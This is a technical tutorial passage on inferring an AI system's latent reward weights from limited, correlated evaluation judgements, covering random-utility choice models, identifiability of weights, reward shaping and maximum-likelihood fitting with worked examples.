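# Inferring an AI system's hidden objective from few, correlated evaluations

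## Hidden weights and observed judgements

Inferring a hidden objective means working backwards from an AI system's choices to a reward function that would account for them. A reward function gives every possible outcome or answer a number, and a system that maximises the function favours those with higher numbers. The auditor (whoever runs the evaluation) sees the choices but not the function, so the function is called a latent objective. Machine-learning researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a known reward and produces behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who posed the problem in 2000, thought the reward function worth recovering partly because it often describes behaviour far more compactly than a policy, which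 specifies what an agent does in each situation.

Compactness matters because an auditor can collect only some of the possible judgements, where a judgement is one observed choice, ranking or score. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, using a list of 500 outcomes that gives 124,750 pairs. Asking about every pair would be expensive, so they chose pairs adaptively, concentrating on those likely to be most informative. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) put 900 of the 19,900 possible pairs from a set of 200 questions to each of 20 language models. All the study's inference calls together cost about $800. Short questions are cheap, but longer tasks cost more. When the same researchers had models choose between pieces of professional work and begin the chosen one,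 they cut the output off at 300 tokens (a few paragraphs) to save money. Arguably, the main shortage is of situations that differ in ways that matter, and a bigger budget does not necessarily provide more of them.

### An "as if" description

An inferred weight describes a system's behaviour. To put a weight on a system's caution is to claim that the system chooses as if it were maximising a reward in which caution counts that much. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) say in a footnote to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that their preference orderings explain how language models behave, and that they intend no claim about mechanism. As *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) explains, a utility function (the economist's term for much the same thing as a reward function) may fit a system's choices well and still leave open what inside the system generates them. An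 assistant might hedge because its training penalised confident mistakes, or because it imitates the cautious prose it learned from, and both could yield the same weight.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences they measured were largely coherent, and more so in larger models, and concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". This coherence shows that a single reward function summarises the choices well, but it is weaker evidence about how the model makes them. Finding that out requires looking inside the network. The philosophical view called interpretationism, however, leaves little difference between acting as if one has beliefs and desires and really having them. On this view, which *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing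 them to it, along with rationality, predicts its actions well enough.

An auditor does not have to choose between these views, because on either one the estimated weights are useful only if they predict choices that were not used to fit them, and such predictions can fail. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites earlier work in which values measured by asking did not reliably carry over into behaviour. Wang and colleagues address this worry by defining a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which avoids questions about consciousness, and by requiring their models to carry out the tasks they picked.

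### Features and weights

A feature is a measured property of an outcome or answer, such as its length or how cautious it is. The symbol φ(x) stands for the list of feature values of an option x, and θ for the matching list of reward weights. The simplest reward multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

r(x) = θ·φ(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …

An assistant that books hotel rooms might judge them on two features: whether the room has a sea view (1 or 0) and its price in hundreds of euros. If the weights are 1 and −2, a room with a view at €150 has reward 1 − 3 = −2 and a room without one at €120 has reward −2.4, so the assistant prefers the first room. The ratio of the weights means that the assistant behaves as if a view were worth €50. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates such weights for a language model from its choices between options.

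The features come from different sources in different studies, which affects what the weights can mean. The cleanest case is *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), in which models chose between investment portfolios. The prompt gave the two features, expected return and standard deviation, so neither had to be measured. Wang and colleagues needed labels for looser properties, such as how unwelcome an honest answer would be to the person asking. They used 15 such properties with 48 levels in all and had the 20 models do the labelling. Agreement between the labellers averaged 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and ranged from 0.30 to 0.82 for individual features. Weights on features near the bottom of that range are harder to interpret, because the models agreed less about how to label them.

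A third option is to take features from inside a network. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) represents each state of an agent's environment by averaged internal activations of the model and models value as a linear function of them. The auditor doesn't have to guess the right properties in advance, but the resulting weights don't correspond to named properties. If the auditor uses named features instead, a property that nobody measured cannot receive a weight, however strongly it drives the choices. Its influence will turn up in the noise or in the weights of features that resemble it.

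### What counts as a judgement

The most common kind of judgement is the forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues described two options, labelled A and B, and told the model to reply with only the letter of the one it preferred. A forced choice shows which option the system prefers, but not by how much. The strength of the preference can be inferred only from how consistently the system makes the same choice.

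A ranking puts several answers in order. A score gives a single answer a number, so even one judgement carries information about magnitude, provided the scorer uses the scale consistently. If so, one can model the score as θ·φ(x) plus an error and fit an ordinary regression.

Whole trajectories are harder. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as everything an agent does while repairing software, and its reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that when the reward is linear, the problem is to find weights whose optimal behaviour accumulates the same expected feature totals as the observed behaviour, with later steps usually discounted. Many rewards meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere. A sensible action may also look bad now but lead to a good result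 ten steps later, so the auditor has to model the system's foresight as well as its objective. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* avoids this by judging each action only by the state it leads to next. This turns a trajectory into a series of forced choices, which is a reasonable simplification when the value of the next state already reflects what comes after it.

### From rewards to choice probabilities

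A system that always took the option with the higher reward would never answer the same question in two ways. Language models do, and a statistical model of their choices has to allow for it. The usual device is random utility. Each option's reward carries a random disturbance ε, independent of the others and fresh on every occasion, and the system takes A over B when

r(A) + ε(A) > r(B) + ε(B).

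Write d for the difference r(A) − r(B). Then A wins exactly when ε(B) < ε(A) + d, and how often that happens depends on the distribution of the noise. Suppose that it is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Hold ε(A) at some value x. The chance that ε(B) falls below x + d is then exp(−exp(−x−d)). To average over all values of x, weight each by the Gumbel density, exp(−x)·exp(−exp(−x)), and substitute u = exp(−x). The average becomes the integral of exp(−u(1 + exp(−d))) as u runs from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + exp(−d)). In full:

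P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It looks simplest in log-odds. The odds of A are the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, and under the formula above they equal the difference in reward. With a linear reward,

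log-odds of A over B = θ·(φ(A) − φ(B)).

In the hotel example the difference is 0.4, so the assistant chooses the room with the view about 60% of the time. The formula depends only on differences between the options, which is one reason choices cannot fully determine a reward.

Published results often give these log-odds in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, where a difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Wang and colleagues report −310 points, pooled over their models, for questions whose honest answer would be very unwelcome. With other features equal, a model would pick such a question over one at the reference level about 14 times in 100.

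The noise represents different things in different systems. Buchanan and Foster show that for a language model that answers with a single token, the Gumbel model describes the sampling step exactly. The network computes a score for each possible token. Sampling from those scores at a given temperature (the setting that controls randomness) gives the same probabilities as adding Gumbel noise scaled by the temperature and choosing the token with the highest total. They could read the scores directly in models with public weights, but had to estimate them from repeated queries in closed models. Even when the scores are visible, each option has only one, so estimating the weights on risk and return still requires a fit across many menus.

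The choice model still applies at temperature zero, where there is no sampling noise. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* argues that the random term then represents variation between dilemmas that the features don't capture. It also warns that a language model that favours whichever option comes first violates this assumption. Wang and colleagues found large biases of this kind in several models. They randomised the order of the options and added a constant to the log-odds to account for the bias towards the first.

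Thurstone's model is the older relative, from 1927, and differs in the shape of the noise. Here the disturbances follow the normal distribution. Mazeika and colleagues use a version in which every outcome has its own mean utility μ and its own variance σ², so that

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If all the variances are equal, the choice between Thurstone and Bradley–Terry is mostly one of convenience. After rescaling, the two curves stay within about one percentage point of each other. They part company in the tails. Where Bradley–Terry expects an upset once in 150 choices, the rescaled normal curve expects one in about 600, so a few surprising answers to lopsided questions pull harder on a Thurstone fit. Letting the variances differ is a more substantial change, because the model can then treat a system as erratic about some outcomes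 and steady about others.

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The system chooses its top-ranked option from the full set, then the next from those that remain, and so on. At each stage, the probability of choosing an option is its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the options still available. If three answers have exp(r) equal to 4, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 4/7 for the first choice times 2/3 for the second, or about 0.38. With two options, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

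One way to fit a ranking of K answers is to split it into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and treat each pair as a separate choice. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that this converges on the right weights when the reward is linear, but that fitting the whole ranking gives a smaller variance in large samples. Pairs from one ranking overlap, so counting them as separate evidence overstates how much evidence there is.

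### Whose objective the weights describe

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that helped to produce ChatGPT, uses much of the same mathematics for a different purpose. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward function to the comparisons, then train the model to score well on it. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the method from the same random-utility assumption. But here the human labellers make the choices, so the weights describe what the labellers favour, whereas in an audit the AI system makes the choices. Mazeika and colleagues caution against confusing the two, because a reward model fitted to human feedback is a training target, not a record of the language model's own values. The two sets of weights could well differ for the same system,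 and an auditor would want to know about that difference.

Human comparison data usually come from many people with different tastes, whereas an auditor of a single model has one respondent, which can answer the same question many times in fresh conversations without remembering its earlier answers. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* therefore treats the models that economists use for varying tastes across a population as unnecessary, although Chawla and colleagues report signs of several competing orderings inside individual models.

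### The running example

The calculations use an invented case. An assistant can answer requests either cautiously, with warnings and a suggestion to consult someone, or directly. The auditor writes ten prompt templates, each for a different kind of request, and words each template in ten ways, giving 100 judgements. The assistant answers cautiously 70 times, split among the templates as follows.

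| Template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious answers out of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The only feature is 1 for the cautious answer and 0 for the direct one. The difference between the options is therefore always 1, and the single weight θ is the log-odds of caution. The assistant leans towards caution if θ is positive and towards directness if it is negative. If θ is zero, both answers are equally likely.

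### Likelihood, standard error, prior and posterior

To estimate θ, the auditor can choose a value, use the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the probability of each of the 100 judgements if that value were true, and multiply the 100 probabilities together. The product is the likelihood of that value. Plotting the likelihood of every value of θ gives a curve that peaks at the maximum likelihood estimate, the weight under which the observed judgements are most probable. This need not be the most probable weight given the judgements, which also depends on a prior distribution over θ.

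The estimate would change slightly if the auditor ran the evaluation again with fresh answers. The standard error measures the typical size of that change. As a rule of thumb, an interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate will contain the true weight in about 95 of 100 such repetitions, if the assumptions hold. The standard error is small when the likelihood is sharply peaked, because even values close to the peak explain the data noticeably worse.

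The auditor also needs a prior, a probability distribution over θ that expresses what they thought plausible before seeing any judgements. It might come from earlier versions of the assistant, or just from the observation that extreme weights are rare. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior, which is the distribution over θ given both the prior and the judgements. The auditor can use the posterior to calculate, for example, the probability that θ is above zero. The prior hardly matters when there are many judgements, but it can matter a lot when there are few. It then makes the estimate less sensitive to each judgement, but a bad prior also pulls the estimate towards the wrong value.

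### Two senses of "correlated"

Two quantities are correlated when knowing that one is above its average makes it more likely that the other is too (or less likely, if the correlation is negative). In AI evaluation, people use the word for two different things that need different remedies.

Features can be correlated. Cautious answers tend to be longer, so an assistant may choose them for their caution or for their length. If every cautious answer in the evaluation is also the longer one, no number of choices will separate the two weights. The likelihood reflects this because its formula includes the feature values. Many combinations of the two weights fit the data about equally well, so the likelihood's peak flattens into a ridge and the standard errors of the individual weights grow. Finding or writing options that break the pattern, such as short cautious answers, helps separate the weights.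 Wang and colleagues did something similar when they added 260 synthetic questions to fill gaps in their pool's coverage of the features.

Responses can also be correlated when two judgements share a source of variation that the features leave out. All ten paraphrases of a template share its subject, and if something about that subject triggers the assistant's warnings, all ten answers will lean the same way. The usual likelihood multiplies the judgements' probabilities together, which is correct only if the judgements are independent given θ and the features. If they are not, the calculation will still return a small standard error, even though grouped judgements can hold far less information than their number suggests.

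A shared subject is a common cause of an assistant's responses, but the responses can also influence each other directly, as when its first answer stays in the conversation and affects its second. In *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook on AI evaluation, Truong and Koyejo (2025) likewise distinguish correlations that arise from a common hidden factor from those that arise from direct links between the observed variables. They also note that evaluation items normally belong to benchmarks, which belong to wider domains, and that treating all items as interchangeable mixes up variation within groups with variation between them. Statisticians have long had models for dependent comparisons. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) describes these as more realistic than the standard models but finds that numerical difficulties complicate their use, which may help to explain why independence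 remains the default assumption.

Even a careful design may not solve the problem. Chawla and colleagues showed their models every pair of items under four wordings and in both orders, and sampled each combination repeatedly, which guards well against a quirk of any one prompt. But no matter how many samples they drew, the answers about a given pair came from only eight distinct conditions. The running example has only one feature, so it cannot have correlated features, but its answers do differ by template. Three templates each gave ten cautious answers out of ten, and the last gave two.

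## Which weights the judgements can determine

An auditor cannot learn some facts about a latent objective from the system's choices, however many they collect. If two sets of weights give every observed choice the same probability, they have the same likelihood, and more data of the same kind will never distinguish them. This is often harmless, because both sets also give the same predictions for every choice the auditor wants to predict. In other cases, their predictions differ once the system faces a situation that the evaluation left out.

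### An added constant

The choices depend only on differences in reward between hotel rooms. Adding 5 to every room's reward would change none of the choices, so the choices can't be used to determine the absolute level of any room's reward.

The constant can even differ from one set of options to the next. If every comparison is between two answers to the same request, anything the answers share cancels out, including the subject of the request. Such data can show that the assistant is more cautious about medicine than about cooking, but not which subject it would rather be asked about. An auditor has to let the assistant choose between requests to learn that.

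Zeng and colleagues note that the likelihood generally has no unique best reward function unless the reward of a reference option is known. Since the zero point is arbitrary, an auditor can set that reward to zero. Each categorical feature needs its own reference level. Wang and colleagues, for example, used 15 properties with 48 levels in total. If every question has exactly one level of each property and every level has its own weight, adding the same number to the weights of all the levels of one property raises every question's reward equally. The auditor therefore has to fix one weight per property, which leaves 33 to estimate.

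Adding a constant to the reward for every step matters when an agent can choose how many steps to take. Adding 1 per step raises the total reward of a ten-step route by 8 more than that of a two-step route.

### Scale and noise

The scale of the random disturbances is β, so a larger β means noisier choices. The log-odds of choosing A over B are θ·(φ(A) − φ(B))/β, and doubling both θ and β leaves them unchanged. In the hotel example, weights of 1 and −2 with β = 1 give the room with the view a 60% chance of being chosen, and so do weights of 2 and −4 with β = 2. Both pairs of weights have the same ratio, so a view is worth €50 in either case.

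β is usually fixed at 1, so a reported weight is really θ/β. This makes ratios of weights safer to compare between two systems than the weights themselves. If all of one assistant's weights are twice another's, its rewards may differ twice as much or its choices may be half as noisy. For a model that answers with a single token, halving the sampling temperature doubles every estimated weight without changing the network.

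Noise is also useful, because without it the choices would reveal only the order of the options. Suppose that an assistant with no noise accepts a view for €30 extra and refuses it for €60. The view is worth something in between, and repeating the questions adds no information. The noisy assistant accepts 60% of the time at €30 and 45% of the time at €60. A straight line through the corresponding log-odds, 0.4 and −0.2, crosses zero at €50, which is the estimated value of the view. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that, in general, noisy comparisons of this kind leave strictly less ambiguity than noiseless ones. They warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the true curve is not the Bradley–Terry one, the frequencies still contain information about magnitude,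 but the formula gives the wrong magnitudes.

### Directions that the comparisons never vary

Suppose every comparison is between a room with a sea view and a room without one that costs €100 less. The feature difference is always (1, 1), so the log-odds of choosing the room with the view are θ₁ + θ₂, and the data can determine only this sum. The true weights are 1 and −2, which give log-odds of −1, so the assistant chooses the view 27% of the time. An assistant that is indifferent to views, with weights of 0 and −1, would choose it equally often, as would one that dislikes views and ignores the price, with weights of −1 and 0.

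With two features an auditor can spot this by eye, but with 33 it takes a calculation. Write Δφᵢ for the feature difference in comparison i, as a column of numbers. Zhu and colleagues work with the matrix

M = (1/n) · (Δφ₁Δφ₁ᵀ + … + ΔφₙΔφₙᵀ),

whose entry in row j and column k is the average product of the jth and kth feature differences. For any direction v in which the weights might move, vᵀMv is the average of (v·Δφᵢ)². An average of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so Mv = 0 exactly when moving the weights along v leaves every reward difference in the evaluation unchanged. These directions make up the null space of M. In the example all four entries of M are 1, and the null space contains (1, −1), the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. A single comparison between two rooms with the same view and different prices would remove it.

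M depends only on the options, so an auditor can check it before collecting any answers. Any numerical package can compute its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a direction that the design cannot determine. Each distinct feature difference can remove at most one such direction, so twenty distinct comparisons cannot determine all 33 weights, even if the auditor repeats each one a thousand times.

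Zhu and colleagues make the weights unique by requiring them to add up to zero. That works when the features merely label the options and the added constant is the only ambiguity. In the hotel example, the data determine only the sum of the weights, which is −1, so this requirement would rule out the correct weights. Their error bound, in its simplest form, measures distance using M, so an error along a null direction counts as zero, and an estimate can satisfy the bound while still being far from the true weights.

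*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends this test to agents that act over many steps. The extended test uses the Hessian of the loss, which is the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Two weight vectors θ and θ′ produce the same behaviour if and only if θ − θ′ lies in the null space of the Hessian. The result assumes a linear reward, a fixed environment, a known β and an agent whose noisy choices follow the sequential counterpart of the Bradley–Terry model.

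For single comparisons, the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood is M with comparison i weighted by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of choosing the first option. These factors are never zero, so the Hessian has the same null space as M. For sequences of actions, the curvature along v depends on how much more v-reward each action brings than the agent would collect on average from the same situation. If no action ever has such an advantage, v cannot affect any choice. The null space is also the same at every θ, so an auditor with a model of the environment can calculate it at any weights, such as all zeros, without knowing the true ones.

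### Features that almost move together

In a large evaluation, two features are rarely perfectly correlated, but they are often close to it. Suppose the differences in caution and in length each have mean 0 and variance 1 and are correlated at 0.9. M then has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. When the choices are close to even, the variances of the estimated weights are about 4/n times the diagonal entries of the inverse of M. Each of those entries is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, compared with 1 for uncorrelated features. The correlation therefore multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by about 5.3 and its standard error by about 2.3.

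With 400 judgements, the standard error of each weight is about 0.23 instead of 0.10. Suppose the estimates are 0.4 for caution and 0.2 for length. Both are less than two standard errors from zero. But an overestimate of one weight usually comes with an underestimate of the other, so the standard error of their sum is only 0.10. The sum, 0.6, is almost six standard errors from zero, while the difference, 0.2, has a standard error of 0.45. The auditor can be confident that the assistant favours answers that are both long and cautious, but has little idea which property matters. The auditor can therefore make good predictions about other long, cautious answers, but not about short, cautious ones.

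Getting each standard error back down to 0.10 would take about 2,100 judgements of the same kind, or 400 if the auditor rewrites the options to remove the correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, it would take 50 times as many judgements as with uncorrelated options, so redesigning the options is the only realistic remedy. Dropping length from the model instead gives caution a weight of about 0.58 with a standard error of 0.10, but the small standard error is misleading because the weight now includes most of the effect of length.

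### Rewards that move between steps

The objective is also ambiguous when an agent takes several steps, because reward can move between steps without changing the total. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug and can either patch the code at once or write a test first. Under reward A, writing the test earns nothing, an untested patch earns 1 and a tested patch earns 3. Under reward B, writing the test earns 2 and any patch earns 1. Both rewards give the direct route a total of 1 and the tested route a total of 3, so with β = 1 the agent takes the tested route 88% of the time under either. Someone who sees only these choices can't tell whether the agent writes tests to get better patches, as under A, or for their own sake, as under B.

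This is an example of potential-based shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with zero for states that end the episode. Then replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which the agent scales down a reward for each step of delay. Over a whole episode the potentials cancel in pairs, and all that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every route. In the example γ is 1, and the potential is 2 when a test exists but no patch does, and 0 otherwise. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the dynamics of the environment.

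Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much of the reward remains undetermined when the auditor knows the agent's choice probabilities perfectly. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions in each, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, leaving 10 free, one per state. Cao and colleagues show that these correspond to the values of the states, meaning the total that the agent can expect from each state onwards. For any choice of values, exactly one reward yields both those values and the observed behaviour.

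Using features can reduce this freedom. Rewards A and B differ only in their weights on "wrote a test" and "delivered a tested patch". Every finished run contains both or neither, so (1, −1) lies in the null space. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show in their 2026 paper that, apart from changes to situations the agent never reaches, the null space consists exactly of the weight changes that amount to shaping. A short list of features may allow no such change. The weights are then identifiable, but only because the auditor's choice of features has ruled out rewards such as B.

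### What other environments and other data resolve

Rewards A and B produce different behaviour if the agent has time for only one step. Under A, a test alone earns nothing and a patch earns 1, so the agent writes the test 27% of the time. Under B, the test earns 2, and the agent writes it 73% of the time. The shaping guarantee no longer applies because the episode can now end in a state whose potential is not zero.

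Cao and colleagues prove that this strategy works in general. If an auditor knows the behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or in some cases under two discount factors, the reward is determined up to an added constant. With 10 states and 4 actions, two environments give 40 equations for 20 unknown state values. An auditor can't easily set an agent's discount factor, but a known chance that the session will be cut off after each step has a similar effect. If that chance is one half, the tested route is worth 1.5 under A and 2.5 under B, compared with 1 for an immediate patch, so the agent starts with the test 62% of the time under A and 82% under B.

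*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines "sufficiently different" precisely in terms of potentials. Two environments are not different enough to distinguish an old reward from a new one if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can both turn the old reward into the new one. Environments that differ only slightly meet this definition in theory but fail to pin down the reward in practice. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations are then badly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated behaviour become large errors in the reward. Caution and length raise the same problem for features.

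The theorem also assumes that the reward stays the same across the two environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly assumes that two experts share a reward. This is a strong assumption for a language model, whose behaviour can shift with the wording of a prompt. An auditor can sometimes detect a failure of the assumption, because the equations may have no solution, which means that no single reward fits both sets of behaviour.

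Other kinds of judgement can help within one environment. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons between complete runs from the start leave shaping undetermined, but comparisons between fragments of runs resolve it. The choice between "write a test and stop" and "patch and stop" separates A from B directly, and comparing a single step with doing nothing even fixes the added constant. However, an agent may never face such choices in its work, so the auditor has to ask about them, and stated preferences do not always match behaviour. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each source settles something the other does not. Most of the sources they study leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so they too recommend data from several environments.

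Skalse and colleagues show that most of the ambiguity in the weights is harmless if the auditor only wants to find the best policy in the environment that supplied the data. Predicting behaviour in other environments is much harder. For example, if an action succeeds half the time, a reward of 4 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 2 either way, so the agent behaves the same under both. If the action later becomes certain to succeed, it is worth 4 under the first reward and 2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on outcomes in this way, behaviour in one environment places essentially no limit on the expected reward of any action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

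Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) conclude in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward is guaranteed to carry over to new dynamics and new safety constraints only if the auditor has recovered it up to a constant. They consider agents that must keep some expected quantity below a limit, such as the number of risky commands they run. Such an agent behaves exactly like one with no limit and a fixed penalty per risky command. The penalty depends on the limit, so a weight that looks like a dislike of risky commands may change when somebody relaxes the limit.

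The same paper shows that shaping is the only remaining ambiguity because of the type of noise. Bradley–Terry noise gives every action some chance of being chosen, so the frequency of a rare action shows how unattractive it is. Other types of noise rule some actions out completely, and the data then show only that the reward of those actions is below some threshold. The same problem arises with language models when developers use truncated sampling, which discards the least likely tokens.

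### Objectives and mistakes

All these results assume that the auditor knows how the system turns rewards into choices. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split an agent into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, which many pairs could produce. It could come from a rational planner maximising a reward R, or from a perfectly perverse planner minimising −R. It could also come from a planner that ignores rewards and follows a fixed habit, in which case the reward could be anything. These pairs behave identically in every possible situation, so no experiment on behaviour can separate them.

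In the Bradley–Terry model, changing the sign of both θ and β leaves θ/β, and therefore the choice probabilities, unchanged. An assistant that favours caution is therefore indistinguishable from one that favours directness but reliably chooses against its own reward.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any pair must be at least about as complex as the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour. A rational planner takes only a short program. Once the behaviour has been described, so does a reward of 1 for doing what the agent does and 0 otherwise. This pair is therefore within a small constant of the minimum. Flipping both signs adds only a few symbols, and the habit with an empty reward is about as short, so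 all three are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the true account of a person would be more complex than these, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

How much this should worry an auditor depends on the purpose of the audit. If the weights are only a summary of behaviour, an assistant that maximises R is equivalent to one that fails to maximise −R, because the predictions are identical. The difference matters if the planner might change. An agent that skips tests because it doesn't foresee their benefits may start writing them when its developers make it more capable, but an agent whose reward gives no credit for reliable patches will not.

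The most common reply is to assume a choice model, such as Bradley–Terry with a positive β. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that some such assumption is necessary, but argue that it cannot come from the observations alone. Researchers routinely make these assumptions. When Wang and colleagues added a constant for the first option, they treated a tendency to pick it as a bias and not as a preference for things that come first. That is surely right, but the choices alone don't establish it. Other assumptions are easier to miss. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly treat the agent as myopic, which makes foresight look like a liking for the immediate step.

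Varying the environment is a limited answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which already covers behaviour in all environments. It can rule out a particular planner, such as a habit of always writing tests, by showing that the agent stops writing them when time is short, but a more elaborate habit can include that exception. New environments help an auditor choose between rewards once the planner is fixed, and they can expose a choice model that fits badly.

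A third option is to report the identified set, which is all the weights that fit the data equally well under the stated assumptions. Skalse and colleagues, following the economist Charles Manski, prefer this to adding assumptions until only one answer is left. A prior could also pick out one answer, but without any help from the judgements. In the hotel example, the set is the line θ₁ + θ₂ = −1. A prediction is safe if it is the same along the whole line, as is the prediction of how often the assistant will pay €100 for a view. Weak assumptions can narrow the set. If the auditor assumes only that the assistant does not dislike views, θ₁ is at least 0 and the weight on price must be −1 or lower. The identified set still depends on the choice model, since with no restriction on the planner it would contain every possible reward, but it shows which conclusions come from the judgements and which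 come from the auditor's assumptions.

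## Maximum likelihood from few judgements

If the comparisons vary along every direction that matters, maximum likelihood can estimate the weights from the judgements. The method works well with hundreds of judgements and a handful of features. With ten judgements, or with dozens of features, it can return an infinite weight, and the software may not warn the auditor.

### The likelihood equations

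For comparison i, let yᵢ be 1 if the system chose the first option and 0 if it chose the second. As before, Δφᵢ is the feature difference and pᵢ is the Bradley–Terry probability of the first option. A product of many probabilities is inconveniently small, so auditors take its logarithm, which peaks at the same weights:

ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

The gradient, which collects the slopes of ℓ with respect to each weight, is

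Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)Δφᵢ.

The gradient is the observed total of the feature differences minus the total that the weights predict. At the peak the gradient is zero, so the two totals match. In a model where every option has its own weight, this means that each option's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024, *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*).

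The Hessian of ℓ is −Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ΔφᵢΔφᵢᵀ. The second derivative of ℓ along any direction v is therefore −Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(vᵀΔφᵢ)², which is never positive. This makes the negative log-likelihood, which fitting software minimises, convex, so any point where its gradient is zero is a best fit. If the design leaves no direction undetermined, there is at most one such point. This argument requires a linear reward. A neural network's own curvature enters the Hessian with either sign, so the software may stop at a fit that is only locally best.

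### Fitting the running example

The standard fitting procedure is Newton's method. It starts with all weights at zero, so that every choice has probability one half. It then computes the gradient and the Fisher information, which for this model is the negative Hessian. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the information, adds the result to the weights, and repeats these steps until the changes are negligible. The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries of the inverse information.

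In the running example every feature difference is 1, so the gradient is 70 − 100p and the information is 100p(1 − p). At θ = 0 these are 20 and 25, so the first step is 20/25 = 0.8. The second step adds 0.047 and the third adds less than 0.001. The estimate also has a closed form: the gradient is zero when p = 0.7, so θ = log(70/30) = 0.847. The information there is 21, which gives a standard error of 1/√21 = 0.218. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 0.42 to 1.27, which corresponds to the assistant choosing caution between 60% and 78% of the time.

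This interval is valid only if the 100 judgements are independent. The gradient depends on the total of 70 cautious answers but not on how they divide among the templates, so the interval would be the same if every template had produced seven. If each answer had an independent 70% chance of being cautious, a template would give ten cautious answers out of ten about 3% of the time, but three of the ten templates did so. The true uncertainty is probably larger, and standard errors that allow for grouped judgements would reflect that.

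### When the estimate is infinite

Suppose an assistant chooses caution 90% of the time, so θ is log(9), or 2.20. Ten independent judgements will all be cautious with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The likelihood of that result is p¹⁰, where p is the probability of caution for a given θ. It keeps rising as p approaches 1, so a larger θ always fits better. Each step of Newton's method adds 1/p to θ, which is always more than 1. The program stops once the likelihood has almost stopped improving, so its estimate depends mainly on its stopping rule. An auditor who had used only the first three templates of the running example would have had this problem with 30 judgements.

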